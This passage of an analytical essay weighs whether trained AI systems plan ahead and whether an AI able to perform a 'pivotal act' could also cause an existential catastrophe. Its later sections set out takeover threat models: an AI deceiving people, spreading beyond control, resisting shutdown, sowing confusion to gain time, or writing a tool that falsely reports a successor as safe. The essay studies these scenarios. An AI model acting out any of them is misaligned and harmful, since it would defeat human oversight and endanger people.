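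Thirty players improved by about 90 rating points over five sessions. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and overlooking less accounts for 46. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, places it in an old debate about whether experts look further ahead or recognise more patterns. When players had more time for each move, they planned further ahead but did not play better, perhaps because they also missed more of what was on the board.

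People look much less far ahead in games they have never played. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied over 1,000 people and 121 games, nearly all new to the participants. Its best model looks one move ahead and checks whether the move helps the player's own line or blocks the opponent's. When it simulated about six games this way, it explained 81% of the variation in people's judgements of who would win, compared with 65% for a version that looked about five moves ahead.

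A player in the one-move model still tries to win, but without a chain of subgoals. A pivotal act would be new to everyone involved, like a game played for the first time, which is some reason to doubt that even very capable planners would plan through a long chain of subgoals to perform one. The comparison is limited because people playing a casual game for the first time have little incentive to think hard.

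A planner can also try to predict the reactions. In the simulations of *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner. Against a partner that copied the agent's last choice, looking two moves ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation rate from 47% to 95%. Looking further ahead made no large difference with any other type of partner tested. Doing so can change the planner's first move only if the planner expects different moves to get different responses.

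A government's response to a worldwide attack on its computers would be much harder to predict. A planner might choose steps that work whatever the government does, or steps that leave it no time to respond. Leaving the government no time to respond would make chaining reliable again, but it would also make the planner far more dangerous.

### When getting closer takes you further away

Planners often judge a step by whether it seems to bring the goal closer, and this can be badly misleading. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested a search that ignores its goal. They simulated a robot that had to get from one point in a maze to another within a fixed time. A small neural network turned the robot and drove it forward, using six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four for the direction of the goal.

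The researchers developed the network's behaviour with an evolutionary algorithm, which tests many slightly different networks, keeps the best ones, and makes altered copies of them. In the ordinary version, the best networks were those whose robots finished nearest the goal. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. In the harder one, a robot had to go a long way in what looked like the wrong direction before it could reach the goal.

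The alternative, novelty search, rewards a robot for doing something that earlier robots haven't done. It scores a behaviour *x* by its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours among the current robots and an archive of unusual earlier ones:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μ*ₖ*)]

Suppose behaviour means where the robot finishes, and *k* is 3. A robot that stops in a familiar dead end, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres from the nearest earlier finishing points, scores 3. A robot that stops in an unexplored corridor, 20, 25 and 30 centimetres from the nearest points, scores 25, even if it is further from the goal. Once robots have finished all over the dead end, a network can get a high score only by steering its robot elsewhere.

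Novelty search, which selects for new behavior, reached the goal of a maze in significantly fewer trials than search that selected for closeness to the goal. In harder mazes, the goal-based search almost always failed, while novelty search succeeded on nearly every attempt. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked farther than those selected for walking far.

Critics can reply that the researchers reintroduced the goal when they chose what counts as novel. A robot's behavior can be new in many ways, such as how often it turns or how much its speed varies, and rewarding those might have produced robots that spin on the spot in many different ways. Rewarding new finishing places was useful because the task was to reach a place. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the measure "must be fitted to the domain". Their program also checked whether each robot had reached the goal,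 to determine when to stop.

This reply is right, but it doesn't explain away the whole result. "Places matter" is much less informative than "go to that place", and the advantage held up when the researchers recorded behaviour in more detail. The goal helped the researchers decide what to explore, but it didn't specify which way the robots should go.

Novelty search is also less promising for a pivotal act than for a maze. A maze's walls limit where a robot can finish, and Lehman and Stanley recommend novelty search for problems with such limits. Driving a simulated robot into a dead end wastes almost nothing, but a company can't build every sort of factory to see which ones are interesting.

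The robots failed in the maze because they had no map and distance to the exit was a bad substitute for one, so this isn't a failure of backward chaining either. Anyone with a map could trace the route back from the exit, even though part of it led away from the goal. Forward planners such as HSP also rely on estimates of distance, but theirs come from a model of what actions do. A planner's score is therefore suspect when it keeps improving but the list of remaining obstacles doesn't get shorter.

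### Planning, acting and planning again

Capable planning is best described as a cycle. The planner works backward from the goal far enough to see what kind of thing is missing, and forward from the present to see what it could do now. It then takes a step that makes progress or gives it new information, corrects its beliefs about the world, and plans again.

People seem to rely less on detailed planning when a goal is far off. *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit* (Ott, Marković and colleagues, 2020) compared people with an ideal planner that worked everything out. While the goals were still far off, 42% of people's choices differed from the planner's, and the choices matched closely only near the end. This may be sensible, since a detailed plan for the distant future takes a lot of effort and is likely to need changing. *Inverse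 Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) similarly reports that a model imitated people better on two simulated road tasks when it looked ahead a limited distance that varied with the situation.

Retries can save a long project, as in the fifty-step calculation earlier, but they help much less if the planner doesn't learn from its failures. The Baba Is You players had three attempts each and made no progress because they replaced one unsupported assumption with another.

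Premise 3 requires only this cycle. The AI must chain in both directions, but it doesn't have to know the whole plan at the start. An AI that replans whenever something blocks it could be more dangerous than one that follows a fixed plan, because blocking one step would not stop it. By contrast, an AI that prepares in secret and then succeeds with a single untested action would need a plan that is complete and almost entirely right before anyone tries it, and people are bad at making such plans even for small puzzles.

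The cycle depends on the goal staying much the same from one round to the next. The officials Lindblom described revised their aims along with their policies, and reached outcomes that none of them had originally sought. If an AI's aims changed in the same way, it could still be good at each step, but knowing its goal today would be much less help in predicting what it would do in a year.

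## Whether trained AI systems plan this way

Developers of modern AI systems train a neural network until it does well at some task, without writing a planner into it. If the network chains backward or forward, it learned to do so during training. An observer can find it hard to tell this kind of planning from habit. A dispatcher who always loads the lorry before sending it to the hospital may be thinking about the empty generator, or may just have learned that lorries leave the depot full.

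### Telling a plan from a habit

A system is less likely to be acting from habit if it can handle problems unlike those it trained on, or if it does better when it has more time before its first move. But a large enough collection of rules of thumb might produce the same results.

The system's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. *What's the plan?* (2026), a study of how language models rhyme and answer questions, cites earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote out arguments for it. This hints at planning, since the model is writing towards an answer it already has, but it also means the written steps can be a poor guide to how the model reached that answer.

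A better test is to change the network's internal activations, the numbers its units produce as it works. Researchers first find a pattern in them that represents a target the network has not yet reached. They then replace only that pattern with one for a different target, and see whether the steps leading up to the target change to suit the new one.

If altering the pattern changes only the last step, the pattern was just a forecast of the ending. If the earlier steps change but don't lead to a goal, the researchers may only have damaged the model. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* similarly defines planning as requiring that one representation help cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. For example, a model about to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". The study found models with features that represent the coming noun and cause the right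 article, and removing those features changed what the models wrote.

In a network that passes this test, the target influences earlier steps, but the network may not have computed a chain of subgoals. Researchers can establish that it did only by tracing how the intermediate steps arise.

### A network that builds routes from both ends

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. Like the planning problems Bylander studied, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete.

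In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues examined a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in component for predicting the results of its moves. The network played on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and ran through its layers three times before each move.

For each square, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that adds up weighted activations, to predict whether and in which direction the player would next push a box off that square. Other probes predicted from which side the player would next step onto it. Both kinds were far more accurate than probes given only the board, so the network must already have computed most of the answer. Together, the predictions for all 64 squares usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still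 for the first five turns, the predictions matched its later moves increasingly well, as they would if the network were using the time to improve a plan.

Bush and colleagues then altered the network's plan. They designed levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and by default it took the short one. Along the short route, they added the pattern that the probes associated with never stepping on a square. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for stepping onto its first square. They did the same for a box with a short and a long route to its target, using 200 levels of each type. The table shows the range of success rates across the network's three layers.

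| What the researchers redirected | Patterns from the probes | Random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

These interventions come close to the test described above, but they changed the route without moving the target. One of the added patterns also more or less supplied the first step of the long route. The researchers removed that pattern once the player had taken the step, so the network still had to find the rest.

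The same study gives only weak evidence of search from both ends. In pictures of the decoded plans, Bush and colleagues saw some plans grow outward from a box and others backward from a target, an analysis they describe as qualitative.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the mechanism in the weights of a network with the same design. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations laid over the board, and 59 of them represent future moves. For instance, a high value on a square in one channel means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it to the right.

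The researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous moment, and the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by only 10.5%. To check that the number of channels didn't explain the difference, they also erased 37 chosen at random from the 59, and the rate fell by 41.3%.

The network builds a route as follows:

1. One set of weights detects the boxes, the player and the targets, and marks a few squares next to them.
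2. A second set extends these marks a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. When a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, which lets another route take its place.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Suppose a box is eight squares from its target and each round adds one square to the route at each end. The two halves meet after four rounds. A route growing only from the box would need eight. This reduction is much smaller than the one expected in planning theory from searching from both ends, because the network works on every square at once and doesn't need to list possible sequences of moves.

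Weights are better evidence than pictures of particular plans because the network uses the same weights on every board. Taufeeque and colleagues also found similar weights in four other separately trained networks. They used their account of the mechanism to improve the original network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, it kept longer routes intact and solved a 40-by-40 level.

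Yudkowsky had asked whether a predictor contains a little goal-oriented mind or something else that gets the same results. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network is a small example of the goal-oriented kind. They call it a mesa-optimiser, meaning an AI that has learned to pursue goals by reasoning internally. Its learned preferences differ slightly from what training rewarded. Training deducted a little reward for every move, but the network's route channels don't record length. It normally takes the shorter of two routes only because that one joins up first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one.

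However, Sokoban is almost ideal for this way of planning. Both ends of every route are visible from the start, and what happens to a box depends only on the squares around it. The network also applies the same weights at every square, so it can easily learn to extend a route step by step. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

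### Choosing the rhyme first

Anthropic's researchers tried changing the target itself in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's smallest model. It writes one word or piece of a word at a time. When it writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could start the line and look for a rhyme at the end, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". Patterns for the words "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Without interference, the model ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green",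 although this didn't rhyme.

In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a word at the line break led the model to end the line with that word about 70% of the time. The same change elsewhere in the text had no effect. We would expect this result if the model had settled on its last word at the line break and then chosen the earlier words to fit.

Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the particular prompts the researchers examined. In a later paper, *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three other families of language models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. They could read information about the coming rhyme from all three families at the end of the first line, and more easily from the larger models. But only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information when it wrote the second line.

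By contrast, *What's the plan?* reports that researchers could change the rhyme in many models. The results may differ because the studies used different methods. *What's the plan?* used steering, which artificially shifts the activations and might change the ending even in a model that doesn't normally use them at that point. Ma and Rui used patching, which copies in activations the model produced for another text, so it stays closer to what the model normally does.

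*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* supports the more cautious view. It found that models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead in couplets. Steering could bring out some planning that the models don't normally do, and more of it in larger models.

A line of verse is also very short, and hundreds of different lines could end in "rabbit", so a model can reach that word without any subgoals on the way. The experiment with Haiku therefore shows a goal influencing earlier choices over perhaps eight words, but it doesn't show backward chaining in the stricter sense.

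### Formal planning problems

Newer models don't have to hold a plan in their activations, because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. STRIPS-style planning problems are a good test of how well this works, since a program can check every step of the plan.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with conventional planning programs on 360 new problems of eight types, including stacking blocks, running lifts and Sokoban. The language models could not use tools, and the planning programs had half an hour for each problem.

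The researchers also gave the models disguised versions of the problems, in which random strings replaced names such as "truck" and "drive". This makes no difference to a planning program, which doesn't use the meanings of names, but a model that relied on knowing that trucks carry things would do much worse.

| Model or program | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
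| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a widely used planning program | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 planning competition | 234 | 234 |

With the disguise, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 41% less often, GPT-5 26% less often and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, therefore depends on familiar words much less than earlier ones did.

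Gemini 3.1 Pro might still have recognised the disguised problems and remembered how to solve problems of that type. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight types from their structure, such as identifying a disguised puzzle about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban, but it never recognised the other four. If memory explained its success, the disguise should have hurt its performance much more on the types it never recognised. Instead, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the recognised types and from 141 to 134 on the others.

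Some of the plans were long, including a correct 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 produced for a lift problem. To have a 50% chance of writing a plan that long without a mistake, a model would need to get each step right about 99.96% of the time.

However, a long plan doesn't always need much search. In block-stacking problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This method always works and moves no block more than twice, so a planner that knows it can handle hundreds of blocks without comparing alternatives. It also solves the Sussman anomaly in the minimum three moves. A model following this method uses the goal to determine where each block goes, but it doesn't work backward through preconditions.

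The results for separate problem types fit this explanation. Corrêa and colleagues found that language models did especially well on problems where the same actions repeat in a regular pattern. On one such type, about making sandwiches for children, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu only 23. On problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu 31. So a high total score may reflect a good stock of recipes and some ability to search, and we can't tell from the total alone how much of each a model has.

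### When nobody says what the goal is

These problems all come with a complete list of actions and an exact goal. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, is a set of simple video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but isn't told the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the games are designed to test whether an AI can explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and then plan.

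A player who hasn't discovered the goal can't work backward from it, so play has to begin with forward exploration. The player might press a button, see a coloured bar grow, and guess that the bar must reach a marked square. The player can then plan backward from that square.

The foundation found that people could complete every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The score measures efficiency as well as success. It compares the number of actions an AI uses on each level with the number people needed the first time they played it, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. An AI scores 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as those first-time players.

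Scores depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard setup, the same for every company's models, a model keeps only any notes it writes for itself from one move to the next. An adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The scores below come from Zeng and colleagues for March and July, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for September, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, for October and November.

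| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *Results* also lists a score of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the setup. This is well above the model's standard score, so it presumably comes from an adapted setup.

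The difference between the setups seems to have more to do with memory than with planning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six when it could keep its earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest this. Its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning its settings allowed, but was at least 96.7% at every setting in the adapted setup, even with reasoning turned off.

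The adapted scores are therefore the better measure of whether a model can discover a goal and plan for it. The standard scores may be more relevant to a pivotal act, however. A months-long project would produce far more information than a model could process at once, so an AI carrying it out would have to choose well what to write down.

GPT-6 Astra's notes show it planning several steps ahead. In one game with coloured mechanisms of adjustable length, it wrote an ordered list of which ones to extend, retract and shorten. It also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. In a separate test where it could write and run code, it wrote a program to find routes in a maze game, added programs for fights and moving guards, and wrote another to check its predictions against what happened.

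Zeng and colleagues had earlier built a similar procedure into the software around a model. Their system makes the model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against its observations, and use the program to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the system scored about 99% on the public games.

A much smaller system can work in a similar way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that try a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out. They use a freely available model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Their method is very close to the cycle of planning, acting and replanning that people seem to follow. It also avoids the mistake of the Baba Is You players, who had to commit to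 a guess before they could test it.

The notes and programs don't show how a model arrived at them. An ordered list of moves looks the same whether the model started from the goal or from the present position. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes the explicit world models, which he has argued for years that AI needs, but points out that outsiders know little about how the system works or how robust this ability is. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

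### One learned mechanism among several

In its strict form, premise 3 is clearly true of some small Sokoban networks, which learned to extend routes from both ends. We don't have comparable evidence for any large model. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote towards a chosen word but showed no sign of a chain of subgoals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved many block problems by following a recipe. Networks can therefore learn to chain in both directions when a task suits it, but the evidence doesn't support treating this as the general form of machine planning.

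There is much better support for the looser claim that what an AI does now depends on what its goal will require later. This claim fits the Sokoban networks, the couplets and the notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote during its games. Even so, it may not hold for every model, because most of the models Ma and Rui tested contained rhyme information but did not use it.

Another reason to grant premise 3 for the most capable systems, whatever happens in their activations, is that they can use planning programs. An AI that can write a route-finder for a maze can also write a program that searches from both ends, or run an existing planner such as Scorpion Maidu, which needs only one ordinary processor. If a pivotal act required chaining in both directions, the AI could use such a program to do it. It would still have to give the program an accurate description of what each action does, and the effects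 of moves in a maze are much easier to describe than a government's reactions.

Researchers could learn more by repeating the rhyme experiment on an agent with a long practical task, such as organising a conference. They would look for the activations that represent its aim, edit them to change the conference's city, and see whether the agent books different flights and writes to different hotels. If its early bookings changed to suit the new city, and researchers could trace each one back through the agent's subgoals, this would support the strict form of premise 3 in a system that works in something like the real world.

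## Whether such an AI could cause an existential catastrophe

Premise 4 is that an AI able to perform a pivotal act could also cause an existential catastrophe, at least in a unipolar world. This claim is only about ability. Similarly, a good locksmith, however honest, could break into most of the houses in town.

If "in a unipolar world" means that nobody, including governments and armies, can restrain the AI, then the premise is true by definition, because such an AI could obviously cause a catastrophe. The premise is substantive only if the phrase means that no second AI has similar power, but people still have their armies, courts and off switches. The AI would then have to get past all of those to cause a catastrophe.

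### How much power it would take

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this kind of dominance its standard name, a decisive strategic advantage, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Its holder could form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination.

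Bostrom thought an AI project would gain this advantage if it got far enough ahead of the others, which depends on how fast AI is improving. If AI systems double in ability every year, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival has a system about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If they double every month, its system is 64 times as capable.

No state has ever held such a position. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that civilisation has always been multipolar, even when the United States was at its strongest after the Cold War, because other countries and companies could still check its government. The United States may have come closer in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. One of Grace's readers argued that it could have dominated the world by using them freely. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from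 losing much of its territory and army and most of its factories. Grace added that even if this had worked, a small group would have found it much harder than a large country would.

But small groups have conquered whole empires. Grace's readers also discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, which began with a few hundred men. Some objected that disease and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI could find allies too, for example by advising one side in a human war.

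No one has ever achieved world domination, which is some evidence that it is hard. This is weaker evidence that it would be hard for an AI, because everyone who has tried was human and had human rivals of about the same intelligence.

An AI could also cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than destruction, since a ruler has to withstand later attacks. An AI could, for example, destroy both civilisation and itself without ever ruling the world. For this reason, Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposes a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe with at least ten million deaths.

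That threshold is too low for premise 4. The Second World War killed several times as many people, and humanity recovered. Sotala suggests that a smaller disaster could still lead to an existential one by weakening the institutions that would have to deal with the next dangerous AI. But if an AI can cause only the smaller disaster, humanity would also have to be quite unlucky for an existential one to follow. Premise 4 therefore requires more than a major strategic advantage, though possibly less than a decisive one.

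### What the AI would have to be able to do

The most direct study of this question is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation that works on security. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI could wipe people out, not whether it would try. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

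The researchers examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. They could not rule out extinction by disease, but communities that isolated themselves would be a serious obstacle. Vermeer notes that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The researchers considered extreme heating a true extinction threat, but they were unsure what an AI would contribute to it, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

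In all three scenarios, the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The objective concerns what the AI aims for, so only the other three bear on premise 4. The study makes extinction look very difficult, but an existential catastrophe doesn't require extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that once people had lost control, they would probably never get it back, and the AI could take as long as it liked to carry out its plans. A permanent loss of control could be an existential catastrophe even if the AI never killed anyone, but the reply assumes that the AI has already taken control and can keep it. Taking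 and keeping control is the harder part, and RAND did not study whether an AI could do it.

**Reach into physical systems.** An AI needs some way to affect the world outside its computers, through machines or people. Another paper from RAND warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control, though it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. An AI may not need force to gain such control. Sotala describes companies that hand over control because it is profitable, and an AI that officially only gives advice but has been right so often that no manager dares to overrule it.

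**Resistance to being stopped.** *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants played senior American officials during a huge cyberattack. Halfway through, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it and were spreading through the world's computers. Many thought that the country's present capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be nearly impossible by that point. They also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so an AI could gain time just by leaving its opponents unsure whom to blame.

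The exercises are evidence of how ready a government is, but not that an AI could spread so far, because the organisers wrote that spread into the scenario. A company could test its own readiness more directly by holding a drill in which it has to find and switch off every copy of a model, including those on customers' machines, and timing how long this takes.

To judge whether an AI could run without people, Jessica Taylor suggests asking whether it could re-create its own substrate, the physical things it runs on. It would have to mine metals, refine silicon, make chips and build the robots that do this work. No AI can do this today, because people still work at every stage of making chips. One way to track progress is to list everything a data centre needs for ten years, from spare parts to electricity, and count how many items still depend on human labour.

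Not every catastrophe requires all three abilities to the same degree.

| Catastrophe | Reach into physical systems | Resistance to being stopped | Running without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI wipes out humanity and survives | Very wide | Until nobody is left | Indefinitely |
| The AI wipes out humanity and then breaks down | Very wide | Until nobody is left | Until nobody is left |
| The AI rules people permanently | Can work through people | Indefinitely | Not needed if people maintain it |

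Permanent rule is therefore the catastrophe that depends least on robotics. An AI that people rely on and cannot replace might achieve this long before it could pass Taylor's test. But it would have to withstand every attempt to remove it, including those that people had centuries to plan.

### Whether the power to save includes the power to ruin

Yudkowsky thinks such an AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In his exchanges with Ngo and Shah, he said that an AI that does useful alignment research is dangerous because of how powerful the work is, whatever method it uses. He compared it to an AI that drives red cars. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they couldn't make it good at driving red cars and incapable of driving blue ones, because driving takes the same skill whatever the car's colour.

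The comparison works if saving the world and ruining it take the same abilities. For some pivotal acts, they nearly do. An AI that could disable AI hardware everywhere, against resistance, would be able to access physical systems worldwide and keep anyone from stopping it. Those are two of the three abilities in the table, and the AI could use them against hospitals and power stations as easily as against data centres. For other acts, the abilities differ much more. An AI that writes software for interpreting neural networks might never have controlled anything outside its laboratory.

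Bensinger adds that destroying the world seems drastically easier than saving it, because saving it requires stopping the dangerous projects without harming anyone else. In Yudkowsky's version of the hardware example, the AI uses its machines *only* on the hardware, and that restriction is a large part of what makes the act hard. If destroying the world requires the same reach and less precision, then any AI that could save it could also destroy it.

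RAND's results are consistent with this, because "easier than saving the world" may still be very hard. But they show that carelessness doesn't help with every part of the task. An AI that wanted to reach the last isolated communities, or to govern people forever, would have to be careful for a long time.

The best reply to Yudkowsky and Bensinger is that an AI's power depends on who helps it. Summarising Ngo's side of the debate, Shah wrote that narrow AI systems might be able to save the world but not to destroy it, because people would carry out the good plans and refuse the bad ones. Ngo would not endorse this wording, because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems for things that could destroy the world.

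People can refuse a bad plan only if they recognise it, and Yudkowsky objected that they often wouldn't. Shah agreed that this could happen, but he thought an AI would need to be more intelligent to cause extinction if people had to carry out its plans. The difference might be large enough for people to finish a pivotal act before an AI reached that level.

The protection that refusal gives depends on how many people have to agree. Suppose a harmful plan needs help from just one of a thousand suitable organisations, and each has a 0.5% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If the plan instead has to get past five particular offices, each with an independent 10% chance of being fooled, its chance of getting past all five is 0.001%. Refusal is therefore a good safeguard where a few careful institutions control something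 the plan requires, but a very poor one where any willing stranger could provide it.

If an AI can carry out a pivotal act by itself in the open world, that is strong evidence that it could also cause an existential catastrophe. The evidence is weak if people do the parts of the act that require power. In that case the AI might still do harm indirectly, for example by writing a tool that reports a dangerous successor as safe. That would make a catastrophe more likely, but the successor, not the first AI, would need the abilities to cause it.

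### The case that institutions would prevent it

Many people think that no AI would ever be in a position to use these abilities, because other powerful institutions would not allow it. Paul Christiano set out much of this view in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies normally spread. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else put together, and it can usually make more money by selling the technology than by hoarding it. In wartime, countries form coalitions and share what they have. He also thought that an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's.

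He roughly estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would give it the output of a ten-trillion-dollar budget, which is still a modest part of the world economy. A company that spent $100 billion a year would reach the same level with a hundredfold increase.

Institutions also have the advantage of owning the land, the power lines and the weapons, and they can cut off an AI's electricity without understanding the AI. They can also prepare. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on becoming resilient and countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than rely on winning a race to the most advanced AI.

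One weakness of this view is that it assumes AI won't improve too quickly. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast improvements in AI could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but he thought such a jump unlikely. A commenter also objected to Christiano's calculation, pointing out that a project needn't outproduce the whole economy if it can overcome the few parts of it that matter, such as the armies of the leading countries.

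Institutions may also give power to an AI. In Sotala's gradual scenario, companies and governments hand over one function after another because the AI performs them better, so it doesn't have to defeat anyone. Competition makes this harder to resist, since a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, considers two ways institutions could prevent AI from destroying humanity. They might ban research that would make AI systems extremely powerful, or they might reliably detect and disable any system that tries to destroy humanity. A ban requires the whole world to agree even though each country wants the benefits of advanced AI, and detection has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful. Humanity survives if either safeguard works, so the risk depends heavily on whether they fail independently.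 If each has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 9% if the failures are independent and 30% if they always happen together. The failures are probably correlated to some extent, because a government too slow to ban a dangerous system may also be too slow to shut it down.

The institutional view is most plausible if the AI improves over many years, needs a lot of hardware and has to do its most important work in public, and least plausible if it improves faster than officials can react or if they have come to depend on it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that a society able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also be safe from criminals, hostile states and companies that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Nobody has shown that society can stop a superintelligence, and the only convincing demonstration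 would require one.

### When there are several powerful AIs

In a multipolar world, rivals might stop an AI that tried to cause a catastrophe. They could look for signs of an attack, repair the weaknesses it would exploit, and help people fight back. In a 2007 talk quoted by one of Grace's readers, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro said that people probably could not monitor AIs that think faster than they do, but that other AIs could. He imagined a large community of AIs and people under a constitution, in which each member has an interest in stopping lawbreakers.

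Rivals might also deter an attack just by being able to retaliate. The usual precedent is nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. But only nine countries have them, as Seth Herd observes in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). A nuclear launch is also hard to hide, so a country knows whom to retaliate against, whereas the players in RAND's exercises did not.

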